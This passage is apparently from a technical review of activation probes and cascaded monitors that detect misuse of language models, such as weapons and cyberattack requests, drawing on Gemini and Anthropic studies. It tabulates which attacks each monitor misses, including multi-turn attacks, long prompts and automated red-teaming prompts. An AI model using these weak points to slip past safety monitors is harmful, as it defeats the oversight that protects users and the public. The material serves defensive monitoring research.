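Training on long prompts reduced the attention probe's miss rate on long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%, and its overall test error of 2.38% was the lowest of any probe in the study. The two miss rates may not be exactly comparable, since 1.34% is not a multiple of 1/231 and the researchers may have used a different subset of prompts.

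But this training cost 22 times as much. The whole training set's activations no longer fitted in processor memory, so the engineers had to build a system that loaded them in pieces. They also had to mix short and long prompts carefully and use smaller batches. A developer training one probe might accept this cost, but one who wants to try hundreds of designs can get nearly the same accuracy for far less with a rolling-means probe trained on short prompts.

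The researchers also trained each design 100 times with different random seeds, which set the probe's starting weights, and kept the version with the lowest validation error. For the selected probe, this reduced the test error only from 2.7% for a typical seed to 2.6%. The median reduction across designs was 0.3 percentage points. Switching from a linear mean probe to the selected design helped much more, reducing the test error of a typical seed from 6.4% to 2.7%.

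Seeds still matter for some designs. A 20-head rolling probe that took the maximum over single tokens at test time improved from 7.6% to 4.5%. The best of the 100 seeds on the test data was often much better than the one the researchers had chosen, but using the test data to choose it would have made the result meaningless. With validation data closer to real use, they might have chosen a better seed.

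Finally, they automated the search for a design with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that uses a language model to modify programs repeatedly, building on the versions that score best. Starting from a simple attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and roughly halved that probe's test error. It arrived at MultiMax-like rules on its own. The final design takes the highest and lowest values of each feature across the text and adds gates that control how much each feature contributes.

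This design had a test error of 2.53%, and its difference from the selected probe was not statistically significant. So far, automated search has matched the researchers' own designs without clearly beating them. Some of AlphaEvolve's apparent progress was luck, because it kept programs that happened to get a good seed. The researchers reduced this effect by testing each program with several seeds.

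AlphaEvolve's search also had the advantage of scoring designs partly on long prompts, though it trained them only on short ones. The table of results omits this advantage. The search's success therefore doesn't show that a search without long prompts would find a design that handles them.

### Training a probe to judge an unfinished response

The Gemini probes read only a user's input, but Anthropic's probe also has to judge the response while Claude is writing it. Each of its training labels applies to a whole exchange and doesn't mark where in the response the harm begins. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three training features meant to deal with this.

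The first is soft labels. An ordinary, or hard, label is 0 or 1. For soft labels, the researchers used a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4 to estimate the probability that each exchange was harmful, and trained the probe to match that estimate. With a label of 0.7, the loss is lowest when the probe also outputs 0.7. This could help when the probe scores a partial response, since training doesn't push it towards certainty in cases where the larger model gave an intermediate probability even with the whole exchange as input. But a soft label still doesn't indicate where the harm begins, and the researchers found that hard labels worked about as well.

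Averaging made more difference. During training, the probe's raw score at each position is the mean over the latest 16 tokens. A single alarm stops the response, so a probe that scored every token separately would have 2,000 chances to raise a false alarm in a 2,000-token response. Averaging requires the evidence to last for more than one token.

In deployment, an exponential moving average replaces this rolling mean so that the system stores only one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores. The researchers didn't try the exponential moving average in training.

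The third feature is a loss that gives most weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

loss = sum over positions t of weight(t) × cross-entropy(t)

weight(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / sum over all positions u of exp(z(u)/τ)

Here z(t) is the averaged raw score at position t. The temperature τ controls how much more weight high scores get. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the highest score, and a very large one weights all positions almost equally. Anthropic used τ = 1.

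Suppose a response has three positions, with averaged scores of −4, −4 and +3. If the exchange is harmful, the cross-entropy penalties are 4.02, 4.02 and 0.05. An equal average would give a loss of 2.70, mostly because of the low scores at the first two positions. Under the weighted loss, the third position has 99.8% of the weight and the loss is only 0.06. The probe can therefore give a harmless opening low scores with little penalty, as long as it gives a high score when the harm appears.

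Suppose instead that the exchange is harmless, with the same scores. The probe is then right at the first two positions and raises a false alarm at the third. Averaging the positions equally gives a loss of 1.03, while the weighted loss is 3.04. The higher loss reflects how the monitor works in deployment, where one confident mistake is enough to cut off a good answer.

The paper explains the benefit with two exchanges that begin identically, only one of which becomes harmful. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 throughout the shared opening, because the same text appears once with each label. The weighted loss lets the probe score the opening as harmless in both exchanges.

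In the tests on the 7,000 jailbreak exchanges, a probe trained with neither averaging nor the weighted loss let the most attacks succeed. Adding either one helped, and adding both worked best. The best window was about 16 tokens long, and much shorter or longer windows did worse. Training on more than about a quarter of the available exchanges did not improve results.

Anthropic's researchers also tried a loss based on the highest score so far. This resembles live monitoring more closely, since an alarm can't be undone. But only the highest-scoring position affects training, which can make it hard for the probe to improve. A version that started with an ordinary loss and gradually moved towards the maximum also did worse than the weighted loss.

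For these tests, the researchers cut all texts to at most 20,000 tokens, so Anthropic's results don't show how its probe would handle prompts as long as Gemini's. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did.

He and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, attribute false alarms of this kind to the training loss. A loss that concentrates on the highest scores can lead a probe to rely on a few technical words, which also appear in legitimate biology and chemistry. The false alarms persisted even though earlier training data had included many harmless scientific examples.

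The modified probe averages the eight highest-scoring windows instead of concentrating on the very highest. During training, a penalty also applies to harmless exchanges when scores vary a lot among the windows that look most suspicious, which discourages isolated peaks. Applying this penalty to harmful exchanges made detection worse, because a real attack may contain separate harmful passages with harmless text between them.

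On three open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, these changes generally improved on Anthropic's method. The paper reports a relative gain of 35.55% in recall at a 1% false positive rate, which would raise a recall of 50% to about 68%. The changes helped much less on the high-stakes data from McKenzie and colleagues, where the probe remained slightly behind the best alternative. Those texts average about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons exchanges, so the probe has less text from which to accumulate evidence.

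In the paper's formula, a new 16-token window ends at every token, so the top eight windows can overlap. One extreme token raises the average of 16 windows, and these could fill all eight places. Averaging the top eight therefore protects less against single keywords than averaging windows that don't overlap would.

### Adding a question before probing

Tillman and Mossing's "prompted probing" adds a yes-or-no question after the text and applies a probe to the activation of the last token before the answer. The researchers think this works because the question leads the model to gather the relevant information at that point. The added question requires computation beyond what the model has already done.

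The question can come only after the conversation or both before and after it. Putting it in both places worked slightly better but takes much more computation if a service monitors several kinds of harm, because the model has to reprocess the conversation for each question. For ten kinds of harm, a 1,000-token conversation and 20-token questions, that means processing about 10,200 tokens. If the question comes only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and reuse the result for all ten questions, for a total of about 1,200 tokens. The main experiments used this version.

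The comparison of methods covered harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. The advantage of prompted probing shrank as the number of labelled examples grew. With enough training data, the probes could outperform the model's own yes-or-no answer, especially at detecting when the model had answered a factual question wrongly.

Prompted probes also generalized relatively well to new kinds of text. The researchers trained probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. They also trained probes on either single messages or conversations and tested them on the other format. In all four comparisons, prompted probes did at least as well on unfamiliar text as ordinary probes that had the same accuracy on familiar text. The comparisons covered only harassment and violence, so they are modest evidence about misuse in general.

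Hollinsworth and colleagues use a more elaborate version. After the model responds, their system adds a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and inserts the answer itself, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the difference between the probe's scores for the two answers. Anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally cancels out, so a suspicious topic alone has less effect.

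### Sparse autoencoders

Prompted probing requires computation every time the monitor runs. Tillman and Mossing also tested a method that does most of its computation during training. It uses a sparse autoencoder, a neural network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a very large set and is trained to reconstruct the activation from them. Each number in an ordinary activation usually contributes to many unrelated things. Because a sparse autoencoder allows only a few features to be active at once, its features often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a tone.

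Tillman and Mossing's autoencoder had about 512,000 features, up to 64 of which could be active for each token. They trained it on activations from 136 billion tokens of general text and then from 7.7 billion tokens of chat. This training required no labels for harassment or violence.

To classify a passage, the researchers took each feature's highest value over all tokens. They then trained a logistic regression on the 1,000 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. With the largest training set, as few as ten features gave competitive results for harassment. The researchers also replaced the rule that keeps the top 64 features with a fixed threshold for each feature, so a monitor doesn't have to compute all 512,000.

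Taking the maximum over tokens helped here, although it had harmed probes on ordinary activations. If a feature responds mainly to threats, its maximum shows whether a threat occurred anywhere in the passage, whereas the maximum of a single number in an ordinary activation has no such clear meaning. For film reviews, taking the maximum did worse than reading the last token, probably because the model had already combined the overall sentiment there.

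With plenty of labelled data, autoencoder probes were about as accurate as prompted probes and better than ordinary ones in most tasks. But they generalised less well, and in two of the four comparisons on unfamiliar text they did worse than ordinary probes that were equally accurate on familiar text. Tillman and Mossing cite earlier studies that found little or no overall benefit from autoencoders, so their own favourable results may depend on the model or the tasks.

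Combining the autoencoder with the question did not work substantially better than using the better of the two alone. Tillman and Mossing recommend prompted probing if the service can handle the extra computation, and an autoencoder if it can't but the developer has the resources to train one. If neither is possible, they consider an ordinary probe a reasonable choice and recommend collecting more labelled examples.

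## Comparing probes with text classifiers and language-model monitors

Researchers have compared probes with other monitors on high-stakes conversations, requests for cyberattacks and attempts to get help with weapons. In each comparison, the best text classifier or language-model monitor made somewhat fewer mistakes than the probe but cost far more to run.

### Counting the operations

Suppose Llama-3.3-70B has just processed a 1,000-token exchange. Each of its activations holds 8,192 numbers. A linear probe needs one multiplication and one addition for each number, or about 16,000 operations per token and 16 million for the exchange.

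A language-model monitor has to process the same text from the beginning. Each of its parameters contributes roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations per token. Attention adds an amount that grows with the square of the length, but for 1,000 tokens this is only about 3% or less. Formulas from McKenzie and colleagues give these totals:

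| Monitor | Operations for 1,000 tokens | Multiple of the probe's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 16 million | 1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.1 trillion | 130,000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16 trillion | 1 million |
| Gemma-3-12B | 24 trillion | 1.5 million |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55 trillion | 3.3 million |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 141 trillion | 8.6 million |

The paper's claim that probes save "six orders of magnitude" therefore applies to monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The table leaves out the monitor's instructions, which add tokens to every exchange, and any reasoning the monitor generates before its verdict.

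More complex probes need more computation than linear ones, but still far less than a language-model monitor. The attention and rolling-means probes in the Gemini study pass each activation through a small network with layers 100 units wide, which takes roughly 100 times as many operations as a linear probe. On Llama's activations, that would be about 1.6 billion operations for the exchange, 10,000 times fewer than an 8-billion-parameter monitor needs. A probe that reads every layer also adds little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* estimates 377,000 operations per token for such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, assuming 46 layers of 4,096 numbers. McKenzie and colleagues list 62 layers of 5,376, which would raise the estimate to about 667,000. Running Gemma itself takes about 55 billion operations per token.

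A language-model monitor needs less computation if it is the same model that handled the exchange, because the operator can append a question and reuse the computation the model has already done, as Anthropic does with self-assessment. A 30-token question to Llama-3.3-70B takes about 4 trillion operations, or 3% of the number needed to read the exchange again. That is still about 250,000 times as many as the linear probe needs. McKenzie and colleagues mention this option but do not test how it would affect accuracy.

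### What the operation count leaves out

These savings depend on the probe reusing activations that the model already computes, which is possible only if the probe runs inside the system that serves the model. Serving software normally discards a layer's output once the next layer has used it. Engineers have to change that software to pass the right activations to the probe without slowing down the service.

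An operator who has kept only the text of last month's traffic must run the model again to check it with a newly trained probe. For a 1,000-token exchange, running Llama-3.3-70B up to layer 31 of 80 takes about 54 trillion operations. Gemma-3-27B could process the whole exchange with the same amount of computation, so the probe no longer saves computation compared with a monitor of that size.

The alternative is to store activations. At two bytes per number, one layer of Llama-3.3-70B produces 16 megabytes of activations for every 1,000 tokens. A service handling a million 1,000-token exchanges a day would produce 16 terabytes of activations a day, compared with about 4 gigabytes of text. McKenzie and colleagues paid less than $10 a month to store 414 gigabytes of datasets and activations. At that rate, storing one day's activations would cost up to $400 a month.

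Like a fine-tuned text classifier, a probe needs labelled examples, and it isn't necessarily much faster to train. McKenzie and colleagues needed up to two hours on one A100 processor to train a probe from stored activations, and about two hours on one newer H100 to fine-tune Llama-3.1-8B. They spent about $7,000 on computing for the whole project, including failed experiments. The large savings come in deployment, when the monitor processes millions of exchanges.

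A prompted language model needs no training data, but its developer still needs labelled examples to choose a prompt. McKenzie and colleagues tried four prompts on each model and found that the choice could matter a lot, especially for small models.

A probe's weights fit only the model whose activations it learned from. Anthropic ran its probe experiments on Claude Sonnet 4, but the probe that monitors Claude Sonnet 4.5 has to read Sonnet 4.5's activations. A developer who releases a new model every few months has to collect activations, train a probe and test it each time. A text classifier can keep working with a new model, although the model may write differently enough that the classifier needs retraining.

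### A test on unfamiliar conversations

The broadest public comparison is the study of high-stakes interactions that McKenzie and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. They trained probes and text classifiers on about 8,000 messages that GPT-4o wrote in English, French, German and Hindi. The messages came in pairs, one high-stakes and one low-stakes. In one pair, someone asks how a coastal town can gather evidence against a chemical plant before its waste does permanent damage, and an anxious teacher asks how to revive interest in a school composting project.

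The test data came from six existing collections: conversations with harmful requests, multilingual prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, medical reports, doctor-patient conversations, social media posts about mental health, and conversations in which a model uses software tools. People wrote the messages or prompts in the first five, while the tool conversations were synthetic. The collections' average lengths ranged from 23 to 804 tokens, compared with 99 for the training data. The probes' AUROC was above 0.99 on new synthetic messages but averaged 0.916 across the six collections.

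The researchers compared the probes with four text classifiers, fine-tuned from models with 1 to 12 billion parameters, and six prompted models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The prompted models often refused to discuss harmful conversations, so the researchers supplied two possible verdicts, "high-stakes" and "low-stakes", and measured the probability each model assigned to them.

The probe did better than all the 1-billion-parameter monitors, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B and both versions of Gemma-3-12B. The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B, the prompted Gemma-3-27B and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B did better than the probe. The size of the gap between the probe and the prompted Llama-3.3-70B is unclear, because the paper gives that model a mean AUROC of 0.929 in one appendix and 0.970 in another. It also gives two figures for the prompted Llama-3.1-8B, 0.877 and 0.916, and the higher one would tie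 with the probe.

Stronger models and longer reasoning didn't reliably improve scores. When the researchers told the monitors to reason before answering, Gemma-3-12B improved from 0.908 to 0.959, but Llama-3.3-70B fell from 0.970 to 0.928. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.960 with reasoning. This may be because GPT-4o produced the labels and "high-stakes" is a vague concept, so a capable monitor could score lower just by disagreeing with GPT-4o. Human reviewers agreed with GPT-4o's labels 87% of the time and with each other 78% of the time.

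Results also varied widely between collections, which the averages don't show. The probe beat every other monitor except Llama-3.3-70B on the multilingual prompts, but it did worse than nearly all of them on the mental-health posts, where it flagged short, harmless remarks such as "What's the schedule?" The researchers couldn't fully explain this. In the tool conversations, the probe missed cases where the stakes depended on the setting. For example, a request for a stock price is more serious when a trading company will act on the answer.

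Some of the probe's mistakes came from single words. It classified a question about picking up a food delivery through an "emergency exit" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed "emergency". It could also misclassify a prompt that advocated "responsible money laundering" as low-stakes. Still, the probe did far better than a classifier based only on word frequencies, so it must have used more than vocabulary.

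A small amount of data from the intended setting improved the probes considerably. In a summary on the forum LessWrong, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) report that 32 labelled examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any other monitor, including the prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The synthetic messages were still useful with 256 real examples, since probes trained only on the real ones did worse.

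This last comparison favours the probe, because the researchers did not fine-tune the text classifiers on the same additional examples, which might have improved them just as much. Still, the result shows that a developer can fix much of a probe's weakness on unfamiliar text with a few hours of labelling.

It may also explain why Tillman and Mossing found probes that beat prompted models without any such step. McKenzie and colleagues point out that Tillman and Mossing trained on real data that was closer to their test data. They also think their own prompts were better optimized, which would have made the language models harder to beat.

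### Which attacks each monitor misses

The Gemini study allows a comparison by type of attack. Kramár and colleagues gave three Gemini 2.5 models a fixed prompt for detecting cyber misuse and tested them on the same nine test sets as their probes. The table shows the percentage of harmless prompts that each monitor flagged and the percentage of attacks that it missed.

| Test set | Selected probe | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite |
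|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts, flagged | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Ordinary long prompts, flagged | 1.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Short hard negatives, flagged | 6.7 | 14.1 | 6.7 | 25.5 |
| Multi-turn hard negatives, flagged | 11.5 | 19.7 | 13.1 | 14.8 |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6 | 8.6 | 16.0 | 11.4 |
| Long attacks, missed | 3.0 | 6.1 | 13.4 | 55.4 |
| Multi-turn attacks, missed | 26.3 | 13.5 | 20.9 | 27.4 |
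| Known jailbreaks, missed | 2.4 | 8.7 | 10.6 | 10.6 |
| Automated red teaming, missed | 42.5 | 20.7 | 33.9 | 41.8 |
| **Weighted test error** | **2.64** | **2.04** | **2.21** | **3.71** |

The selected probe had a lower weighted error than Flash Lite but a higher one than Flash and Pro. The simple linear probe that averages over tokens did much worse, with an error of 6.18%. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models.

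The paper says in one place that a rolling-means probe that takes a maximum at test time "outperforms all LLMs", but its table gives that probe an error of 2.50%, which is worse than Flash and Pro. Even the best probe in the table, the attention probe trained on long prompts, had an error of 2.38%.

The weighted errors are hard to verify. The paper's stated weights are 5 for missed attacks, 2 for false alarms on hard negatives and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. Applying these weights to the printed error rates gives about 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the selected probe, while the paper reports 2.04% and 2.64%. The five monitors named here rank in the same order under either calculation, but Pro and the selected probe are almost equal in the recalculation. The researchers also warn that their confidence intervals are wide and mostly overlap. The data therefore support a tie between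 the best probes and the best language models about as well as they support a narrow win for Flash.

The error rates on individual sets are more informative. Flash missed half as many multi-turn attacks and disguised red-teaming prompts as the probe. Both kinds of prompt require a reader to follow a conversation or story to work out what the user wants, which a general language model can do by reasoning about the text. The probe missed fewer of the known jailbreaks and long attacks and raised fewer false alarms on the hard negatives.

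Pro is more capable than Flash but wasn't a better monitor. It flagged fewer harmless prompts but missed nearly twice as many short attacks. The researchers also tried eight other monitoring prompts. Compared with the original, some reduced false alarms and others reduced misses, but none reduced both.

The ranking also depends on how much a developer cares about each kind of mistake. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the comparison with one fifth of the weight on missed attacks. The selected probe then had an error of 0.88%, ahead of Pro at 0.94% and Flash at 1.32%. The researchers could raise the probe's threshold because it outputs a score, but the language models gave only a verdict, so their error rates stayed the same. At the higher threshold, the probe missed 70% of the red-teaming prompts, so it is the better choice only for a developer who cares about false alarms above almost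 everything else.

### Comparing monitors at the same refusal rate

Anthropic's comparison in *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this problem by holding every monitor to the same false-alarm rate, set as a refusal rate of 0.1% on WildChat. The attacks came from red-teamers, people who try to break safeguards, and were the same roughly 7,000 weapons exchanges that the researchers used to compare probe designs.

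The probe on Claude Sonnet 4 was compared with two fine-tuned text classifiers, one built from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of its size. Both classifiers read the user's input and the response, the same text available to the probe. A language model judged whether each response was harmful by checking it against a list of details that a useful answer would contain.

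The all-layer probe missed about 1.4% of attacks, doing better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the one based on Haiku. The researchers tested the probe only on exchanges from red-teamers whose work was not in the training data, so it couldn't succeed by recognising a particular person's earlier attacks.

These results are better than those of McKenzie and colleagues, probably in part because the task was different. Anthropic's probe was for a narrower kind of harm and was trained on a large set of exchanges about the same subject. It also used every layer instead of one. The two studies differ in too many ways to show which of these mattered most.

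Monitors with the same refusal rate on WildChat can still differ in how often they refuse particular users. WildChat is a general collection, and most chatbot users rarely ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals. The probe raises extra false alarms on harmless science, so a biologist could find it much more annoying than the 0.1% figure suggests. To compare monitors fairly for such users, a developer would need to set the thresholds on scientific conversations too.

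The probe and the text classifiers also made different mistakes. On the jailbreak exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' scores did with each other. *Activation Monitoring*, which compares simple probes with text classifiers, found that their errors were uncorrelated and that the probes were more robust to adversarial attacks. A probe can therefore help a service that already has a good text classifier, even if the probe is slightly worse on its own.

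### Why AUROC misleads when harm is rare

AUROC suggests a smaller gap between monitors than a developer may see in practice. Consider two imaginary monitors:

- Monitor A gives 80% of harmful cases a higher score than any harmless case. It can't distinguish the other 20% from harmless cases at all.
- Monitor B gives every harmful case a score somewhere within the range of the highest-scoring fifth of harmless cases, but can't separate the two within that range.

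Monitors A and B both have an AUROC of 0.9. Under A, 80% of harmful cases score above every harmless case, and the rest score above a harmless case half the time, which gives 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5. Under B, every harmful case scores above 80% of the harmless cases and, on average, above half of the rest, which gives the same sum. But at a false positive rate of 1%, A catches 80% of harmful cases and B only 5%.

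A service that handles millions of exchanges can't use Monitor B on its own, because the monitor would have to flag more than 10% of harmless traffic to catch most of the harmful cases.

In McKenzie and colleagues' study, the prompted Llama-3.3-70B caught 55% of high-stakes cases at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 43% for the best probe. Some monitors also ranked differently on this measure than on AUROC. For example, the prompted Llama-3.1-8B had a lower AUROC than the probe in the main comparison but caught more high-stakes cases at this false positive rate.

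Even recall at a 1% false-positive rate can look too favourable if harm is far more common in the test data than in real traffic. Half of McKenzie and colleagues' test cases were high-stakes. With that mix, about 98% of the probe's alarms at this threshold would be correct. If only 100 of 100,000 exchanges were high-stakes, the probe would catch 43 and raise 999 false alarms, so only 4% of its alarms would be correct. For the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, 5% would be correct. The researchers conclude that neither the probes nor most of the other monitors could work alone if every alarm affected a user.

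Low false positive rates are also hard to measure. The doctor-patient conversation dataset had 86 test cases, about 43 of them low-stakes. One false alarm among those 43 is a rate of 2.3%, so the dataset is too small to measure performance at a 1% rate. A developer needs about 10,000 harmless conversations to observe ten false alarms at Anthropic's rate of 0.1%. A useful comparison of monitors should therefore report the number of harmless cases it used, along with recall at a false positive rate the service could accept.

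### When each monitor is the better choice

A probe is the best choice when a service has a lot of traffic and little computation to spare for monitoring. Suppose a developer can add only 1% to the computation that Llama-3.3-70B uses to read its traffic. A second copy of that model could then check a random 1% of exchanges. With a recall of 55%, it would catch about 0.5% of all high-stakes cases. Llama-3.1-8B could check about 9% of exchanges, so it could catch at most about 9% of the cases. The probe is less accurate, but it could check every exchange and catch 43% of the cases.

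A language-model monitor is often better when there is less traffic or a larger budget. It does well on disguised requests and on conversations that gradually become harmful, and the developer can change its instructions in minutes when a new kind of misuse appears. It can also use facts from outside the exchange, such as who the customer is, if the developer includes them in the prompt.

A fine-tuned text classifier makes most sense for a stable, well-defined kind of harm with plenty of labelled examples. In Anthropic's test of such a case, the Haiku classifier did slightly better than the probe. A text classifier is also the natural choice for a company that uses models from several suppliers, because the classifier can check all of them without access to their activations.

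These conclusions come from models released in 2024 and 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. The probe in McKenzie and colleagues' paper improved from 0.887 on Llama-3.1-8B to 0.916 on Llama-3.3-70B, while the prompted models themselves improved by about 0.05 in both of the paper's sets of figures. Prompted monitors may therefore gain more from better models than probes do, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

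## Setting thresholds and passing doubtful cases to a stronger monitor

When harm is rare, even an accurate probe raises far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million exchanges a day, 100 of them harmful. A probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate flags 90 harmful exchanges and about 100,000 harmless ones, so fewer than one alarm in 1,000 is correct. If the service refused every flagged exchange, it would turn away about 100,000 legitimate requests a day. Checking the alarms by hand instead, at five minutes each, would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers.

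The usual solution is to have a second, more accurate monitor examine only the flagged exchanges. If it keeps 95% of the true flags and 0.5% of the false ones, about 86 true flags and 500 false ones remain. About one flag in seven is then correct, and six reviewers could check them all.

To match this on its own, the probe would need a false positive rate of 0.005%, or one false alarm per 20,000 harmless exchanges, while catching 86% of the harmful ones. Measuring that rate would take about 200,000 harmless exchanges, which would produce only about ten false alarms.

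The second monitor can only remove alarms, because it never receives the ten harmful exchanges that the probe missed. Overall recall is therefore 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%, and a perfect second monitor would raise it only to 90%. This makes high recall more important than a low false positive rate for a first-stage probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that their probes did substantially better at false positive rates of 20% to 40% than at 1%. A service can accept such rates if a false alarm only leads to some extra computation.

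### Choosing a threshold

One way to set a threshold is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that an exchange is harmful, M the cost of missing a harmful exchange and F the cost of a false alarm. Flagging is the better choice when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, or equivalently when

p > F / (F + M)

If missing an attack is 999 times as bad as refusing a legitimate request, the service should refuse any exchange with more than a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If an alarm only passes the exchange to the next monitor, a false alarm does much less harm, so the threshold should be much lower. The same probe can therefore need one threshold for escalating an exchange and a higher one for refusing it.

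A probe's score usually isn't this probability, because harmful examples are much more common in training data than in real traffic. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and the probe gives an exchange a score of 0.99. In the training data, that score could mean odds of 99 to 1 that the exchange is harmful. In the service above, where only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the same score would then mean odds of about 99 to 100,000, or a probability of about 0.1%. Developers therefore set thresholds by measuring error rates on test conversations.

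Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted error in which one percentage point of false alarms on ordinary traffic counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. Because the weights apply to rates, their practical effect depends on how common attacks are. In the imaginary service, one point of false alarms is 100,000 exchanges and ten points of missed attacks is ten exchanges. The weights seem to favour harmless users strongly, but here they would make one missed attack as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

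Another approach is to limit the false positive rate and catch as many attacks as possible within that limit. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this in *Constitutional Classifiers*, which describes an earlier version of Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse. One text classifier read users' inputs and another read the model's outputs. The researchers tried many pairs of thresholds and chose the pair that caught the most jailbreaks while the whole system stayed within several limits. For example, the system could wrongly flag at most 5% of single-turn WildChat queries, and at most 0.5% more multi-turn queries than the model refused without classifiers.

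The first prototype of the classifiers was designed to put robustness ahead of everything else, and as a result it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. This was acceptable for testing whether red-teamers could defeat the classifiers at all, but no company could have offered the prototype to customers.

### Two ways to build a cascade

A cascade needs a rule for which exchanges to escalate. In a one-threshold cascade, the system escalates every exchange that the probe scores above the threshold to the second monitor, which determines whether it is harmful. The system lets all other exchanges pass.

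A two-threshold cascade passes exchanges whose probe score is below the lower threshold, treats those above the upper threshold as harmful, and has the second monitor classify the rest. The one-threshold design is the special case in which no score can reach the upper threshold.

The expected cost per exchange is the same in both designs:

expected cost = first-stage cost + escalated share × second-stage cost

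When harm is rare, nearly all escalated exchanges are harmless, so the share of exchanges that a one-threshold cascade escalates is almost equal to the probe's false positive rate. Suppose that rate is 1% and the second monitor is Llama-3.1-8B, which takes 16 trillion operations to check a 1,000-token exchange. The second monitor then adds an average of 160 billion operations per exchange, while a linear probe on Llama-3.3-70B adds 16 million. The cascade's compute therefore depends almost entirely on how often the probe escalates.

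A two-threshold cascade can also make fewer mistakes than either monitor alone. In this example, the probe has ranked six prompts from least to most suspicious:

| Position in the probe's ranking | True label | Language model's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless | Harmless |
| 2 | Harmless | Harmful |
| 3 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 4 | Harmless | Harmless |
| 5 | Harmful | Harmful |
| 6 | Harmful | Harmful |

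The language model misclassifies prompt 2. The probe misclassifies at least one prompt at any threshold, because it ranks prompt 4 above prompt 3. But if the probe classifies prompts 1, 2, 5 and 6 and the language model classifies prompts 3 and 4, every verdict is correct, and the language model runs on only a third of the prompts. This works because the probe's mistakes are on prompts it scores near its threshold, while the language model's mistake is on a prompt far enough from the threshold to be left to the probe.

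In a live service where harm is rare, the upper threshold saves the second monitor little work. Suppose 1,000 of the 100,000 exchanges that the probe flags score above it. Sending these to the second monitor too would increase that monitor's work by about 1%. Refusing them without that check could add up to 1,000 wrongful refusals to the 500 that the cascade already makes. An upper threshold makes more sense when attacks are common or when the service cannot wait for the second monitor's result.

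### Results on Gemini and Llama

Kramár and colleagues tested two-threshold cascades that combined a probe with a Gemini model. A simple version sent the Gemini model every prompt whose probe score fell within a fixed distance of the probe's usual threshold. A better version set the two thresholds separately, because false alarms and missed attacks had different weights.

To find the best pair, the procedure first assigns every prompt to the language model. It then reassigns prompts to the probe from both ends of the ranking, choosing the steps that add the least weighted error per call avoided. Some steps, such as reassigning prompt 2 in the table, reduce the error.

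A developer can also choose randomly between two settings for each prompt. If one escalates 2% of prompts with an error of 2.2% and the other escalates 6% with an error of 2.0%, using each half the time escalates 4% on average, with an average error of 2.1%. This can help a service meet an exact budget, but it can't reduce the error below that of the better setting. It is also a poor choice for a misuse monitor, because a refused user could retry the same prompt and get a different setting.

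Combining the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash and escalating 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe (2.64%) or Flash (2.04%) alone. At another setting, the combination still had a lower error than Flash at about one fiftieth of the cost. Since the probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as Flash, this second setting must have escalated about 2% of prompts. An appendix to the paper contradicts the 8% figure, giving the share escalated at the first setting as about 3%. The shares at both settings also depend on the test data, where attacks were far more common than they would be in real traffic.

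Flash was a better second stage than the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro at every cost, even though the comparison left out the cost of Pro's reasoning. Beyond the best setting, sending more prompts to the language model increased the error.

The accuracy gain is uncertain. The 95% confidence intervals are wide, and most of them overlap. The intervals for probes account for variation between random seeds, but not for the small size of some test sets. The researchers also drew the curves by trying many thresholds on the test data, so the best point on a curve may partly reflect luck. They consider this a minor problem because they varied only one parameter. The cost saving is more certain, since it follows directly from how rarely the cascade calls the language model.

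McKenzie and colleagues tested a different cascade on high-stakes conversations. They ranked all cases by probe score, sent a chosen share from the middle of the ranking to a second monitor, and averaged the two scores for those cases. They also tried sending cases from the top or bottom of the ranking, and replacing the probe score with the second monitor's score, but found that sending the middle cases and averaging the scores was the most consistent method.

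With the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B as the second monitor, escalating 40% of cases gave the same mean AUROC as running that monitor on every case, using 40% of the compute. For most of the second monitors, a cascade could do better than either the probe or the monitor alone. The exception was the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the strongest of them, where the cascade used much less compute and came close to the monitor's accuracy but did not exceed it.

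Escalating cases from the middle of the ranking would fail in ordinary traffic. Half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the middle was roughly where high-stakes and low-stakes cases met. If only one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, the middle consists of harmless exchanges. The system would send those to the stronger monitor and never escalate the most suspicious ones. A service copying this design needs to escalate cases from much higher in the ranking.

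### Why different mistakes help

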